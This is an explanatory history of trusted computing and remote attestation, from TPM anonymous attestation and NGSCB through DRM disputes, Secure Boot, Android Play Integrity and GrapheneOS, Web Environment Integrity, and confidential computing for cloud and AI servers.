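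As an example with small numbers, let n = 77, R = 9, S = 4 and Z = 15, and let the TPM have f = 2 and v = 4. When divided by 77, R^f = 81 leaves a remainder of 4 and S^v = 256 leaves 25. The issuer picks e = 7 and needs a number A whose seventh power also leaves 4. Because it knows that 77 is 7 × 11, it can calculate that A = 53 works. The product of the three remainders is 4 × 4 × 25 = 400, which leaves 15, the value of Z. In the real scheme n has more than 600 digits, and the TPM splits f into two parts to save the issuer some computing.

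If the TPM showed A and e to a verifier, the verifier would recognise them on the next visit. The TPM therefore proves that it has a credential without showing it, by a method called a zero-knowledge proof. Camenisch introduces the idea with a simpler case, in which a prover knows the secret x behind a public number y = g^x:

1. The prover picks a random number r and sends t = g^r.
2. The verifier replies with a random challenge c.
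3. The prover sends s = r − cx.
4. The verifier checks that g^s × y^c equals t.

The check succeeds for a prover who knows x, because g^(r − cx) × g^(cx) = g^r. The verifier can't work out x from s, because the random r hides it. Someone who doesn't know x can prepare t and s for one guessed challenge but not for two, because correct answers to two different challenges with the same t would let them calculate x. With 1,024 possible challenges, a cheat succeeds once in 1,024 attempts on average, and the chance of passing eight rounds is about one in 2^80.

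The TPM and its computer use a more elaborate version of this to prove that they hold numbers f, e and v that fit the credential equation. They disguise A with a new random factor each time. A hash function generates the challenge, so the proof is a signature, which the TPM can use to certify a new attestation key. The issuer saw the endorsement key when it granted the credential, but it can't match a later proof to that machine, even with a verifier's help.

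The proof alone would make every genuine TPM look the same, including one whose secret somebody had stolen. Each proof therefore comes with a pseudonym:

N = b^f (mod p)

Here p is a large public prime and b is a number, called the base, that can be derived from the verifier's name. The TPM also proves that the f in the pseudonym is the f in its credential. A verifier that always uses the same base sees the same pseudonym each time a machine returns, but two verifiers with different bases see different pseudonyms for that machine and can't match them. If the TPM picks a random base instead, even a single verifier can't recognise the machine. If a thief extracts f from a TPM and publishes it, every verifier can put f on a list, raise its own base to the power f, and refuse any machine that presents the result. Nobody has to certify the list, because anyone who sees a leaked credential can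 check that it satisfies the equation.

Stronger privacy makes stolen keys harder to exclude here. Suppose a thief sells one key to 1,000 people and nobody publishes it. With a fixed base, all of them appear to a verifier under one pseudonym, which the verifier can block once it appears too often. Nobody would notice the sharing if the bases were random. Brickell and Li (2007), in *Enhanced Privacy ID*, proposed a variant with stronger ways to exclude compromised chips.

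Critics focused on who chose the base. Weis and Bogk wrote that a verifier that chose the base could weaken the protection as much as it liked. Schoen accepted that the scheme was better in theory than the certification authority, and that it at least let users see when a verifier could link their visits. But two companies could agree to use the same base and match their records, and users would have to accept this or go without the service. He contrasted this with cookies, which users can delete to get a new identity. The consortium said in its presentation on the scheme that it expected privacy groups to notice if verifiers shared a base. Older chips did not have the scheme, and Weis and Bogk cited IBM's figure of more than 16 million PCs sold with them.

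Anonymous attestation hides which machine is attesting but still reveals what software it runs, so it did nothing about lock-in or pressure to run approved programs. Schoen called it the second-best solution for the general public and said the best was for companies not to demand attestation at all.

### European governments

The Article 29 Working Party, the European Union's advisory body on data protection, published its *Working Document on Trusted Computing Platforms* in 2004. It had met representatives of the Trusted Computing Group several times in 2003 and was pleased that the group had adopted several of its suggestions in version 1.2. It thought the technology could be useful in company networks, but it found the benefit to consumers less clear and observed that most applications so far concerned DRM.

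The paper rejected some member companies' claim that people could freely choose whether to use the system. In an office, the employer owns the computer and decides how much control to give its employees. Consumers could still choose in 2004, but the Article 29 Working Party doubted that this would last. It expected that the TPM's broad industry support would likely make it "a necessary feature to participate in the information society", which could also affect freedom of speech. Schoen had made a similar argument about opting in.

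The Working Party also called direct anonymous attestation an improvement, but noted that application developers could still choose the certification authority instead, and that a single authority might hold huge amounts of information. It asked the consortium to make random bases the normal choice, use names only when necessary and for short periods, and explain the system to users in plain language. It wanted protection that did not depend on users taking action, and security that was proportionate, so that reading a news site would require less proof than opening a medical file. The consortium replied two weeks later, on February 6, according to Stanford CIS's *TCG article 29 reply* (2004).

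After hearings in 2003, the German government made more specific demands, which Bechtold summarised in Stanford CIS's *German government TCG and NGSCB* (2004). It wanted owners to be able to move all the keys they needed for software, data and online services to another machine, and to turn off the chip in hardware. Several certification authorities were to compete under government supervision and be unable to link a machine's attestation keys. The government also wanted certification with zero-knowledge proofs, an arbitration council for disputes, and an exemption from licence fees for non-commercial open source projects.

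It warned against using trusted computing to shut out competitors, but it did not endorse owner override, which some participants had asked for, or any other particular solution. Bechtold approved of this. He was more sceptical of the demand that DRM systems respect users' right to make private copies, since German law at the time largely let publishers of films and music prevent copying.

The government later went further for devices in public administration, requiring that the owner have sole control over trusted computing and ruling out giving outsiders even part of that control. In October 2014 the German standards institute, DIN, objected to adopting the consortium's new specification as an international standard, partly because future products might not meet the government's requirements (DIN 2014).

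### Who checks the chip?

Every proposal so far relies on the TPM doing what its specification says. Schoen credited Rüdiger Weis with asking how owners could know that it does. Any hardware might contain hidden functions, but a cryptographic chip also holds secrets and can leak them undetectably. For example, a chip could keep generating a signature with new random numbers until the result ended in the next bit of a stored key, then send that one. This would take two attempts per bit on average, and a maker who knew the trick could recover a 256-bit key from 256 signatures. If the chip encrypted the key first, the signatures would look normal to everyone else.

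In June 2003 the consortium answered questions from the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association. It conceded that it could not completely rule out a manufacturer building a TPM that departed from the specification and gave access to stored keys. Weis and Bogk quoted this answer and called for independent international inspection. They also drew attention to the word "voluntarily" in Microsoft's promise that it would "never voluntarily" put a backdoor in its products. Their slide's only entry for Intel was a minute of silence at the German economics ministry's hearing that July.

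The German government wanted all the security functions in a separate chip, because combining them with a processor or chipset would make them hard to test. A chip with more functions has more places to hide something, and an inspector has to understand every function. Manufacturers, however, were moving toward combined chips. By September 2004 IBM laptops used a National Semiconductor part that combined the TPM with the controllers for the keyboard, mouse, printer and floppy drive.

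Laboratory testing partly addressed this problem. The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products, have assurance levels from 1 to 7. In 2004 the Article 29 Working Party expected trusted computing platforms to reach no more than level 3, while bank cards needed at least level 4. Infineon's TPM later reached an enhanced level 4, and the company also worked with the British government's security agency to meet its requirements, according to Electronic Specifier's *Infineon's TPM security chips are first to receive global TCG and Common Criteria certification*. Certification means that experts have examined a design and some samples, but owners still can't open the chips in their own computers to confirm that they match.

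## Which parts were dropped and which shipped, 2004–2012

NGSCB was a main attraction of Microsoft's hardware conference in 2003. A year later, CRN's *Microsoft Shelves NGSCB Project As NX Moves To Center Stage* reported that executives at the same event had confirmed the project would be "canned", because customers and software firms did not want to rewrite their programs for it.

Microsoft spent much of the next day denying CRN's report that it had canned NGSCB. eWeek's *Microsoft* (2004) quoted Mario Juarez, the product manager, as saying that NGSCB was "alive and kicking". CRN had reported Juarez as saying that Microsoft was shelving the project because of the rewriting. But "canned" was CRN's own word, and Juarez also told CRN that Microsoft had not decided how to fit NGSCB into Longhorn, the next version of Windows, and would use the code in some form.

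Still, he was describing a large retreat. In the original design, a program was protected only if its maker moved the sensitive part into an agent. Microsoft now wanted to protect existing programs without changes but had not worked out how. In *NGSCB*, an analyst's note from the end of that month, Cherry (2004) advised companies to leave the technology out of their plans until Microsoft published documentation.

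Microsoft promised an NGSCB update by the end of 2004 but did not provide one. IT World Canada's *Silence fuels speculation on Microsoft security plan* reported that by early 2005 the company had closed the discussion group and emptied the product page, and that the preview it had given developers in 2003 was largely obsolete. "Unless they do something soon, I think NGSCB is dead," Cherry told the magazine.

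In April 2005 Microsoft confirmed that the only parts of its trusted computing plan in Longhorn would be support for the TPM and secure startup, a feature that protects the data on a lost laptop. Greg Sullivan, a Windows product manager, told IT World Canada that this was the "first manifestation" of the plan and that the rest might follow over time. Secure startup became BitLocker, which shipped in late 2006 with Longhorn, by then renamed Windows Vista, but only in the Enterprise and Ultimate editions.

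BitLocker used two of the original ideas, measurement and sealed storage. Vista left out the nexus, curtained memory, the protected paths to the keyboard and screen, and attestation to outsiders. Intel finished its part of the hardware, LaGrande, which reached business PCs in 2007 as Trusted Execution Technology, but there was no nexus to run on it.

### Why Microsoft gave it up

Microsoft never formally cancelled NGSCB or published its reasons, so the explanations rest on remarks by its staff and on outsiders' inferences.

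The best-documented reason Microsoft changed Palladium is that developers did not want to rewrite their programs. Juarez gave this reason to both CRN and eWeek. In Fisher's eWeek article, *Microsoft Modifying Palladium* (2004), he conceded, "We initially required a lot of application rewrite." He also admitted that his team had no plan for managed code, the programming model on which Microsoft was building much of Longhorn. Developers who followed Microsoft's advice for Longhorn therefore could not use its new security functions.

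The hardware made this problem worse. Suppose a software firm's customers own 1% of all PCs, adding an agent costs $1 million, and the firm would earn $2 more from each customer who can use it. The firm needs 500,000 such customers to recover the $1 million, so 50 million PCs must have the new hardware. PC makers had little reason to add the hardware before there were programs for it. Directions on Microsoft's *Secure PC Effort Continues* (June 2003) warned that they might balk at the work because customer demand was uncertain.

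Meanwhile, new AMD and Intel processors could mark areas of memory as data and refuse to run code from them, which blocked a common method of attack. This protection was easier to adopt than NGSCB because most programs needed no rewriting, and Windows could turn it off for those that did not work with it. Juarez denied that it had replaced NGSCB, but said Microsoft had not foreseen such innovations in hardware.

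Delays to Windows explain Microsoft's second retreat on NGSCB better than its first. Microsoft cut other major features from Longhorn in August 2004 to get it finished, and the following spring it reduced NGSCB to secure startup. But the first retreat, the redesign Juarez announced in May 2004, came before those cuts.

Another explanation is public backlash. Techdirt's *Microsoft No Longer Into Trustworthy Computing By Any Name* (2004) said that the details scared people, Microsoft changed the name, and it finally killed the project. Peter Biddle, who had started the work, said in 2008 that negative perception had done more than anything else to end it. He was in a position to know, but he also had a reason to prefer this account to one in which the design was impractical. The timing fits his account poorly, since Microsoft gave NGSCB top billing in May 2003, after nearly a year of attacks,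 and thought that the hostility had eased after that summer. Critics did keep up their attacks after the redesign. eWeek's *Dont Trust Trusted Computing*, written about two years after the 2003 conference, still held that the main purpose was to stop people copying software.

The need to rewrite programs is probably enough to explain the redesign of May 2004, and delays to Windows probably explain why so little remained a year later. It is impossible to tell from the record how much the backlash contributed. Companies that told Microsoft that rewriting was too much work may also have wanted to avoid a controversial product, and nobody published what they said. The function that survived, sealed storage for the owner's own disk, was the one critics minded least, but it was also the one that needed no new processor and no rewritten programs. Both explanations therefore predict that it would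 survive.

### Copy protection without the chip

Vista still gave film studios a protected path for their content. During playback of a protected high-definition disc, the player's components ran in a process whose memory ordinary programs could not read. Windows checked that the components and drivers had valid signatures, and it could blur the picture or turn off a video output that lacked approved encryption. None of this required a TPM or a signed report to a remote server about the computer's software.

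In a December 2006 essay, Peter Gutmann, a computer scientist at the University of Auckland, attacked the costs of Windows Vista's content protection. He argued that graphics card makers had to build and test the protections, so every buyer would pay for them, including people who never played a protected film. If a driver leaked its secrets, Microsoft could revoke it, and everyone who owned that hardware would lose functions they had paid for. He said the specification might be "the longest suicide note in history". Microsoft replied in January 2007 that the restrictions applied only while someone played content that required them, that the content's owner chose them, and that a PC without them could not play such discs at all. It conceded that the protections used extra processor time. Gutmann had worked mainly from Microsoft's documents and had not measured a finished system, so his estimates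 of the cost to ordinary users were weaker than his account of who would bear it.

The discs' encryption failed within weeks of his essay. A hacker recovered film keys by searching the memory of a software player on an ordinary PC, the attack that curtained memory was meant to stop. The licensing body revoked the keys of the players involved, and their users had to install updates to watch new releases. Copies already made stayed in circulation. Biddle and three Microsoft colleagues had predicted this in a 2002 paper on what they called the darknet, the networks through which people share copies. Slashdot's *4 Microsoft Engineers Predicted DRM Would Fail 10 Years Ago* quotes their conclusion that even sophisticated DRM is "inherently ineffective" if such a network is efficient enough, and reports that Biddle was nearly fired over the paper.

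Sony BMG, one of the four big record companies, used a cruder method: hidden software on its music CDs. The Windows expert Mark Russinovich found the software on his own PC in October 2005 and traced it to one of the company's discs. Playing the disc on a PC installed a program that limited copying and a driver that concealed it. The driver hid every file whose name began with a certain string of characters, so virus writers could hide their own files by using the same string. Sony BMG's first removal tool opened another security hole. In November the company recalled the discs, after selling about two million, and Texas and the Electronic Frontier Foundation sued. A 2006 settlement gave buyers replacement discs and free downloads, and in 2007 the Federal Trade Commission obtained payments of up to $150 for people whose computers were damaged.

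In a 2012 talk, *The Coming Civil War over General Purpose Computing*, the novelist and campaigner Doctorow generalized from such cases. He argued that DRM needs programs that a computer's owner can't see or stop, and that anyone who hijacks such a program can hide from the owner too.

Record companies gave up DRM on most downloads because it strengthened Apple at their expense. Apple sold most of the music sold online, with DRM that it did not license to competitors, so those songs played only on Apple's software and players. This was the kind of lock-in that Anderson had described. EMI began selling songs without DRM through Apple in 2007. By early 2008 all four big labels were selling them through Amazon, partly to build up a competitor to Apple, and in January 2009 Apple announced that it would drop DRM from the rest of its songs. Subscription music, films and e-books kept DRM.

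### The chip that most owners ignored

Many more computers had a TPM than used one. By the consortium's count, PC makers had shipped hundreds of millions of TPMs by 2012, and Doctorow said that year that most computers had one, though they were more common in business laptops than in home PCs. Makers usually shipped the chip switched off, and the owner had to turn it on in the firmware settings. Apple put TPMs into some of its first Intel-based Macs but wrote no software to use them.

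Most of the uses that took hold served the machine's owner. Companies encrypted laptops with BitLocker or similar products and kept the keys to their internal networks in the chip. Google's Chromebooks, on sale from 2011, used the chip to protect users' encryption keys and to stop an attacker from reinstalling an old version of the system with known security flaws.

Remote attestation to unfamiliar parties hardly existed on PCs. Many TPMs shipped without a manufacturer's certificate, and the certification authorities that the design assumed existed only as experiments. Film and music services could not require attestation because most of their customers could not provide it. Stallman later added a note to his essay on treacherous computing, calling the TPM "a total failure" as a platform for DRM.

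A Chinese regulation of October 1999 barred foreign encryption products without official approval, so PC makers generally sold machines in China with no working TPM. In 2007 the Chinese government published a specification for its own chip, the Trusted Cryptography Module, which Chinese firms make and which does much the same job with Chinese encryption algorithms. The regulation was older than any TPM, so fear of trusted computing can't have caused it. But it showed which government would worry most about depending on American security hardware, a question Anderson had raised. The consortium eventually accommodated China by letting version 2.0 of the TPM use Chinese algorithms.

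### Who approves the software that starts

While attestation stalled, makers of consumer devices were directly controlling which software their products could run. TiVo built its digital video recorders on Linux and published its changes as the GPL required, but the recorders would not start a kernel that lacked TiVo's signature. Owners could read and change the code but could not run their modified version on the recorder they had bought.

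The Free Software Foundation responded with version 3 of the GPL in June 2007. Anyone who sells a consumer device containing software under this license must supply whatever a buyer needs to install a changed version, including signing keys. The rule exempts devices that nobody can update and products sold for business use. It also lets a network refuse a modified device if the change harms the network, so some servers could still reject altered software. The Samba developers adopted the new license within weeks. Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux, kept the kernel under version 2 because he thought device makers were entitled to decide what their hardware ran. Version 2 therefore still allowed TiVo's lock on the kernel, which had started the dispute.

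Phones and game consoles also restricted what software their owners could run. Apple's iPhone, on sale from June 2007, ran only software that Apple had approved. Sony's PlayStation 3 initially let owners install Linux, but an update in April 2010 removed this option after the hacker George Hotz claimed to have got round the console's protections. Owners who declined the update could not play online or run newer games. This was the kind of pressure that Schoen had warned of in 2003, and Sony applied it without a TPM. US copyright officials allowed owners to break the locks on phones from July 2010. In 2012 they renewed this exemption for phones but refused to extend it to tablets and consoles.

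Doctorow distinguished "lockdown" from "certainty". Under lockdown, a device starts only software signed with keys chosen by its maker. Under certainty, the owner chooses the keys, and the device truthfully reports what it is about to start and lets the owner decide whether to proceed. He put Apple's phones under lockdown. Android phones would let the owner tick a box and run anything, but could not check the software before it started, which he called "freedom, but not certainty". He attributed both arrangements to the TPM, although the locks work through the firmware. The distinction still holds because it depends on who controls the list of keys. It leaves out attestation, however, in which a machine that reports truthfully to its owner may also have to report to a third party such as a bank.

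Windows 8 tested the distinction on ordinary PCs. In September 2011 Matthew Garrett, a developer at the Linux company Red Hat, pointed out that a PC whose firmware held only the keys of Microsoft and the PC's maker would not start Linux. Microsoft's rules for hardware makers who wanted its Windows 8 logo, published that December, settled the question differently for two kinds of device:

| | PCs with Intel or compatible processors | Devices with ARM processors |
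|---|---|---|
| Secure Boot when sold | On | On |
| Can the owner switch it off? | Yes, when physically present | No |
| Can the owner change the list of keys? | Yes, when physically present | No |

Owners of ordinary PCs could therefore make sure their machines started only software they trusted, if they knew how to set this up, while Microsoft's own ARM tablet would start only software Microsoft had approved. Market position is one likely reason for the difference. Microsoft dominated PCs and had faced antitrust cases over them, but it was a newcomer to tablets, where it competed with Apple's locked iPad.

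Like Schoen's owner override, the PC rule depended on the owner being at the machine, but it gave owners less control. They could change what the computer would run, though a TPM would still record the change and a quote would still report it.

Even so, most people would never open the firmware settings, so the keys that came with the PC mattered most, and nearly every PC came with Microsoft's. In 2012 the developers of Fedora, a version of Linux sponsored by Red Hat, decided to pay $99 to get a small loader signed with Microsoft's key. The loader would then start their own signed kernel. Anderson had expected Linux distributors to pay for a certificate, though this one was cheap and an owner could do without it. Techrights (2013) quoted a journalist who wrote that nobody in the Linux community liked the Secure Boot mandate, and that they still couldn't agree on how to deal with it.

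### Anderson's predictions for the PC

Anderson's 2003 list gave dates for some of its predictions and can be checked against what had happened by 2012. The test is a little unfair to him because he assumed that Microsoft would ship its design, and if his warnings helped to prevent that, they also helped to make his predictions wrong.

| What Anderson expected | What had happened by 2012 | Borne out? |
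|---|---|---|
| Protected documents trap customers in Microsoft Office | Microsoft sold tools for protecting documents, but companies did not routinely exchange files this way. Its newer Office format became an international standard in 2008 | No |
| Songs come with limits on playing and lending | Many download shops imposed limits until the labels dropped them. Subscriptions and film rentals kept them | For a time |
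| Companies and courts delete documents remotely | In July 2009 Amazon deleted *Nineteen Eighty-Four* from customers' Kindle e-book readers because the seller lacked the rights. No court had ordered it | On a locked device, not on PCs |
| Microsoft makes Chinese users pay for software | In 2008 Microsoft's update turned the desktop black every hour on pirated copies of Windows, without using a TPM. Piracy remained common | Hardly |
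| By 2010 a US president could turn off China's PCs | Trusted computing gave nobody this power, and China kept most foreign TPMs out | No |
| Volunteers lose interest in free software because changed versions won't run | Linux kept growing. TiVo's recorders and similar devices did refuse changed versions | The lock, but not its effect |
| By 2008 the cost of switching trusted computing off is intolerable | Most PC owners never switched it on. PlayStation 3 owners faced this choice in 2010 | Not on PCs |
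| The security chip disappears into the main processor | Ordinary PCs mostly still had a separate chip. Windows tablets with ARM processors ran the TPM as firmware | Beginning |
| Smartcard makers lose their market | Banks and phone companies bought more smartcards than before | No |

Where Anderson was right, a single company had usually designed the device and locked it before selling it. Amazon already controlled the software on its readers, so it did not need an attestation quote to know what they were running. The iPhone had no old programs, so Apple did not have to persuade software firms to rewrite them, and developers who wanted to reach its customers wrote new ones on Apple's terms.

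## Attestation in phones, browsers, games and cloud servers, 2013–2026

Remote attestation to third parties was rare on PCs but spread on phones. Google certified Android phones, ran the main app store and had its own software on nearly every Android phone sold outside China, so it could check a phone for any app that requested it. In 2022 Richard Stallman, who had earlier dismissed the TPM as a platform for copy protection, added to his old essay that the menace had become "terrifyingly real", citing Google's check as his example.

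### How an app checks a phone

Google's first attestation service was SafetyNet. Google introduced its replacement, Play Integrity, in February 2022 and shut SafetyNet down in January 2025. *AttestLens* (MacDonald and Herwig, 2026) describes how both work. When an app requests a check, Google's software on the phone gathers evidence and sends it to Google's servers. Google returns a signed verdict, which the app passes to its developer's server. The verdict covers whether the app is the unaltered version from Google's store and whether Google has certified the device. It can also report missing security updates or an app that is recording the screen.

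In the Trusted Computing Group's design, the verifier received measurements and judged them itself. Few verifiers on PCs ever kept the lists of accepted software this required. With Play Integrity, Google makes the judgment and the bank or game company receives the result. App makers therefore don't have to keep such lists for thousands of phone models, and Google also gets to decide which operating systems pass.

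GrapheneOS is a version of Android built for privacy and security. It runs on Google's Pixel phones and, like Google's Android, checks its software at startup with the bootloader locked. But it fails the device check because, as ilsoftware.it's *GrapheneOS rompe il muro delle banche* explains, it is not a certified image.

The same phones also supported a more open kind of attestation, which GrapheneOS recommends in its guide for app developers and Android has required since version 8. The phone's secure hardware signs a report that includes a fingerprint of the key used to sign the operating system. GrapheneOS publishes its fingerprints, one for each phone model, and a bank can add them to the list it accepts. The strongest level of Play Integrity uses the same hardware function, so banks could accept GrapheneOS without giving up hardware-backed proof.

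It would take them some work. They would have to update the list for each new phone, and GrapheneOS concedes that some cheap phones shipped with broken versions of the function. Google recommends Play Integrity to developers because it handles these differences for them.

MacDonald and Herwig searched 125,421 Android apps, which they collected in April 2025, for traces of either service. About 90% had none. The shares below follow from their counts:

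| Kind of app | Apps examined | Refer to Play Integrity | Refer only to SafetyNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least a million downloads | 69,312 | 9.3% | 4.0% |
| Banking | 12,847 | 2.5% | 7.8% |
| Government | 814 | 2.0% | 10.8% |
| Games | 20,000 | 1.2% | 3.7% |

These figures understate how often an ordinary user encounters attestation, because the researchers counted every app with "bank" in its internal name, however small or neglected, and people do most of their banking with a few large ones. Still, most banks evidently managed without a working check. Apps that referred only to SafetyNet were calling a service that no longer existed, so any that still worked were letting everyone in.

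The researchers also found that most apps referring to Play Integrity did so only through other companies' components, such as Google's Firebase and reCAPTCHA. Some developers may therefore have adopted attestation without deciding to, as Schoen had feared in his 2004 review of the consortium's principles.

### Windows 11 and the games that followed

On PCs, Microsoft made the TPM hard to avoid. It began requiring the chip in new Windows 10 computers in 2016, and Windows 11, released in October 2021, officially installs only on a PC with TPM 2.0, firmware capable of Secure Boot and a fairly recent processor. Windows uses the chip for the owner's benefit, to protect the disk key and sign-in credentials. Installing Windows 11 doesn't involve sending anyone a quote, the chip's signed report of the PC's state.

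The protest was mostly about money and waste, and few people complained that the chip would report on them. The American consumer group PIRG estimated that as many as 400 million working PCs could not move to Windows 11. Microsoft ended free support for Windows 10 in October 2025, apart from a year of extended updates for home users.

But the requirement built the installed base that Palladium had lacked, and game companies soon used it. In 2021, Riot Games began blocking Windows 11 players from *Valorant* if their PCs lacked TPM 2.0 or had Secure Boot turned off. *Battlefield 6* and *Call of Duty: Black Ops 7* followed with similar requirements in 2025. For *Call of Duty*, Activision verified the PC's state through a Microsoft cloud service rather than relying on the PC's own report.

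Game companies began to require attestation once most customers could provide it, as Schoen had predicted in his argument about opting in, although Windows 11 owners had not chosen the TPM chip for games.

The check helps against cheats that load before Windows, because they change the boot record. It does little against a cheat on a second computer that reads the game's memory through a card in the first, because the measured software stays the same. It also doesn't help people who play on Linux, where these games don't run. Players have complained about this and about anti-cheat software that runs with the highest privileges on their machines. The companies kept the requirement, and they had support that banks lack, because honest players also want cheats excluded.

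### Web Environment Integrity

In 2023 Google tried to bring attestation to websites. Wiser (2023), in *Intent to Prototype*, announced the plan to developers of Chromium, the open-source basis of Google's Chrome browser, on May 8. It would have worked like this:

1. A script on a web page asks the browser for a token.
2. The browser passes the request to an "attester", usually part of the operating system.
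3. The attester signs a token stating that it trusts the environment in which the page is running.
4. The page sends the token to the website's server, which checks the signature.

Google planned to start with Android. Websites were already collecting details about each visitor's browser to tell people from bots, which also lets them track people. Wiser hoped that a token would replace this practice. The token would also have let websites reliably identify the software a visitor ran, the power that Schoen had warned about in 2003.

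The first objection came four days later, from someone whose modified phone would have failed the check. Wiser replied that he had the same concerns and suggested a "holdback", in which Chrome would withhold tokens from a share of eligible visitors so that a website that required tokens would turn away many ordinary customers.

In the earlier example, a bank has 100 customers, each worth $100 a year, and saves $5 on each one who attests. If all of them can attest but the browser withholds tokens from five, requiring tokens saves the bank $475 and loses it $500 in business, so the bank doesn't require them. But in EFF's *WEI?*, the Electronic Frontier Foundation expected websites to tell people to reset their browser data until they got a token. If two of the five do that, the bank saves $485 and loses only $300. The holdback would have to be large to still deter websites from requiring tokens,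 and EFF noted that Google had a reason to keep it small, because it could charge more for advertisements when it could show that real people had clicked on them.

The holdback also made the tokens less useful against fraud. Wiser pointed out that bots could send no token and pass for visitors whom the browser had held back, and fraud-protection companies had told Google that this would reduce the scheme's value. Rick Byers, another Chromium developer, asked what would happen to people who wanted to build their own browser, and Wiser's only firm answer was the holdback.

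Most of the protest came in July. Chris Palmer, who had recently left the Chrome team, urged his former colleagues to retract the proposal. He expected publishers to reject browsers that allowed extensions, including ad blockers, and thought Google would be treating its customers as adversaries for a marginal security gain at best.

Michaela Merz, a participant in the discussion, liked the idea at first because she thought it would let a website prove to its visitors that nobody had tampered with its code, perhaps under pressure from an outsider. Wiser replied that this was an integrity check "in the opposite direction", which was an interesting area but a different proposal.

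By September Google had begun to back away from the proposal. At a meeting of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, Google's Philipp Pfeiffenberger conceded that neither browsers nor users had an incentive to maintain a holdback. The minutes, W3C's *Fighting Fraud without Fingerprinting* (2023), list "No DRM for the web" among his conclusions. On November 2 Google (2023) said the Chrome team was no longer considering the proposal. It instead announced a narrower experiment for video and audio players embedded in Android apps.

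Apple had already done something similar with much less trouble. Since 2022 its devices have obtained "Private Access Tokens", which websites can accept in place of a puzzle that tests whether the visitor is human. According to HTTP Toolkit, the website learns only that a trusted provider has verified the device. Mozilla (2026), the maker of Firefox, praises the privacy of this design because a site can't link a visitor's tokens to each other, but objects that the site can still learn from a token that the visitor's device is under Apple's control. *The Register*, quoted in *Google Abandons Web Environment Integrity API* (2023), thought Apple's scheme less worrying because far fewer people used Safari than Chrome. A website can't demand something that only Apple's customers have without turning away everyone else.

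### Banks, identity checks and bot tests in 2026

Three years after it dropped the browser proposal, Google was testing another way for websites to check visitors' devices. It announced Google Cloud Fraud Defense, the successor to its reCAPTCHA test, on April 23, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). When the system suspects a bot, it can ask the visitor to scan a code with a phone. An Android phone needs a recent version of Google Play Services to pass, so one without Google's software fails, even if the visitor is browsing on a desktop computer.

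Most people learned of this requirement only when a Reddit user found it on a support page. Doctorow (2026), in *Google's new remote attestation scheme is every bit as terrible*, presented it as the successor to the abandoned browser proposal. It is milder so far, because Google describes phone verification as an experimental preview and offers visual and audio puzzles as alternatives. If Google withdrew the puzzles, the effect on visitors would be about the same as under the 2023 proposal, without any change to the browser.

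Payment has caused GrapheneOS users the most trouble. Keverenge (2026), in *GrapheneOS calls out Google over the shortage of Google Wallet alternatives*, reports that Google's documentation excludes phones with modified systems from contactless payment in Google Wallet. GrapheneOS called Google's check a "phony security check" because it admits phones that haven't been patched for over a decade. Google's published rules partly support the complaint. To pass the strongest check, a phone on Android 13 or later must have had a security update within the past year, but a phone on Android 12 or earlier doesn't need recent updates. An old phone without recent updates can therefore pass while a fully patched GrapheneOS phone fails.

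That doesn't prove GrapheneOS's claim that Google's motive is commercial. Google may just not want to break payments for people with old phones. Whatever the motive, a bank mostly learns from the check whether Google has certified the phone, which is a poor guide to whether the phone is secure.

Horne (2026), in *GrapheneOS isn't pulling any punches in its beef with Revolut*, reports that the financial app Revolut again locked out some GrapheneOS users in August. Revolut cited security, though it still supported Android 9, released in 2018. In the Netherlands, ASN Bank customers reported from October that the bank's app still showed their accounts on GrapheneOS phones but intermittently blocked payments through Wero, a European payment system. *Wero payments and Play Integrity checks in the Dutch ASN Bank app* (2026) reports that the bank had made no announcement by early November, so the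 evidence comes from users and the replies they received from customer support.

Governments have also adopted the checks. The plans for a European Union age-verification app listed device checks by Google's Play Integrity and Apple's equivalent, and a request on the project's public page, *Do not add Google Play Integrity integration*, urged the developers to drop them. Bank customers can switch banks, but people who must prove their age to use a service may have no other approved app. According to Android Authority's *GrapheneOS says Google is making life harder for rival operating systems*, GrapheneOS complained that governments were helping to lock out competitors through their own services instead of preventing it. By November, GrapheneOS was threatening legal action under EU law against contractors it blamed for the blocks.

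The exclusion is only partial. GrapheneOS estimates that about 90% of banking apps work on its system, which fits MacDonald and Herwig's finding that few of them check attestation. Around a dozen apps now deliberately allow GrapheneOS, after six to eight companies changed their rules. Its users in Europe can pay in shops with several other apps, but those in North America, about 35% of all its users, have hardly any.

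Critics disagree about the remedy. The phone maker Volla and its partners proposed UnifiedAttestation, an open-source alternative in which members would certify each other's systems. According to Android Authority's *No banking apps on your custom ROM?*, GrapheneOS also opposed this because it believes no group of phone makers should decide which systems other people's apps accept.

Mozilla's alternative would let websites stop bots by limiting how often each visitor can do something, without checking the visitor's software. This works if each visitor has something that is hard to get in bulk, such as a paid subscription or a phone number. A company whose customers already have one of these issues them tokens. The customer's browser exchanges a token for a credential with a hidden balance, which websites can raise or lower according to the visitor's behaviour. Websites don't learn who the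 visitor is or which company issued the token. The design is unfinished, and Mozilla admits that hiding the issuer makes it harder to notice a company that issues tokens carelessly. It also addresses only bots, and wouldn't help a bank detect malware on a customer's phone.

### Servers that prove themselves to their users

Cloud computing created a demand for proof in the opposite direction, from the company's machine to the customer. A hospital that rents a server normally has to trust the operator, whose staff control the machine. In confidential computing, the processor encrypts the memory of the hospital's virtual machine (a simulated computer that shares the hardware with others) so that the operator's software can't read it. The processor also measures the software that starts there and signs a report of the result. The hospital checks this report before sending the key that decrypts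 its data.

The steps are the same as in Microsoft's film rental, but here the customer takes the studio's place, and the cloud company owns a machine holding data it cannot read. IBM's example against owner override, a bank that lies about its own servers, describes the risk fairly well.

Intel's version of the technology, SGX, was for a while used both for copy protection on PCs and to protect programs on servers. On sale from 2015, it could run part of a program in a protected area of memory. PCs needed it to play Ultra HD Blu-ray discs, because the licensors wanted the keys kept out of the owner's reach. From 2021 Intel left SGX out of its new consumer processors, so PCs built with them could not play the discs. It kept SGX in its server processors because server customers were willing to pay for the protection, while few people watched such discs on a PC.

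By 2020 Microsoft, Google and Amazon were all selling some form of confidential computing. The protection later had to cover AI chips too, because AI programs pass their data from the main processor to an accelerator. The Trusted Computing Group says newer accelerators can set up an encrypted connection that ends inside the customer's protected machine. Nvidia built confidential computing into its data-centre chips from the H100 onwards, and proposals to govern AI chips would reuse some of these functions.

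Apple extended the idea to the general public in June 2024 with Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too large for an iPhone. Apple records a measurement of every server software release in a public, append-only log, and an iPhone encrypts requests only to servers that can attest to running software in that log. Apple could still release bad software, but doing so would leave a public record. It also publishes the software images for outside researchers to inspect and has offered rewards of up to $1 million for finding serious flaws.

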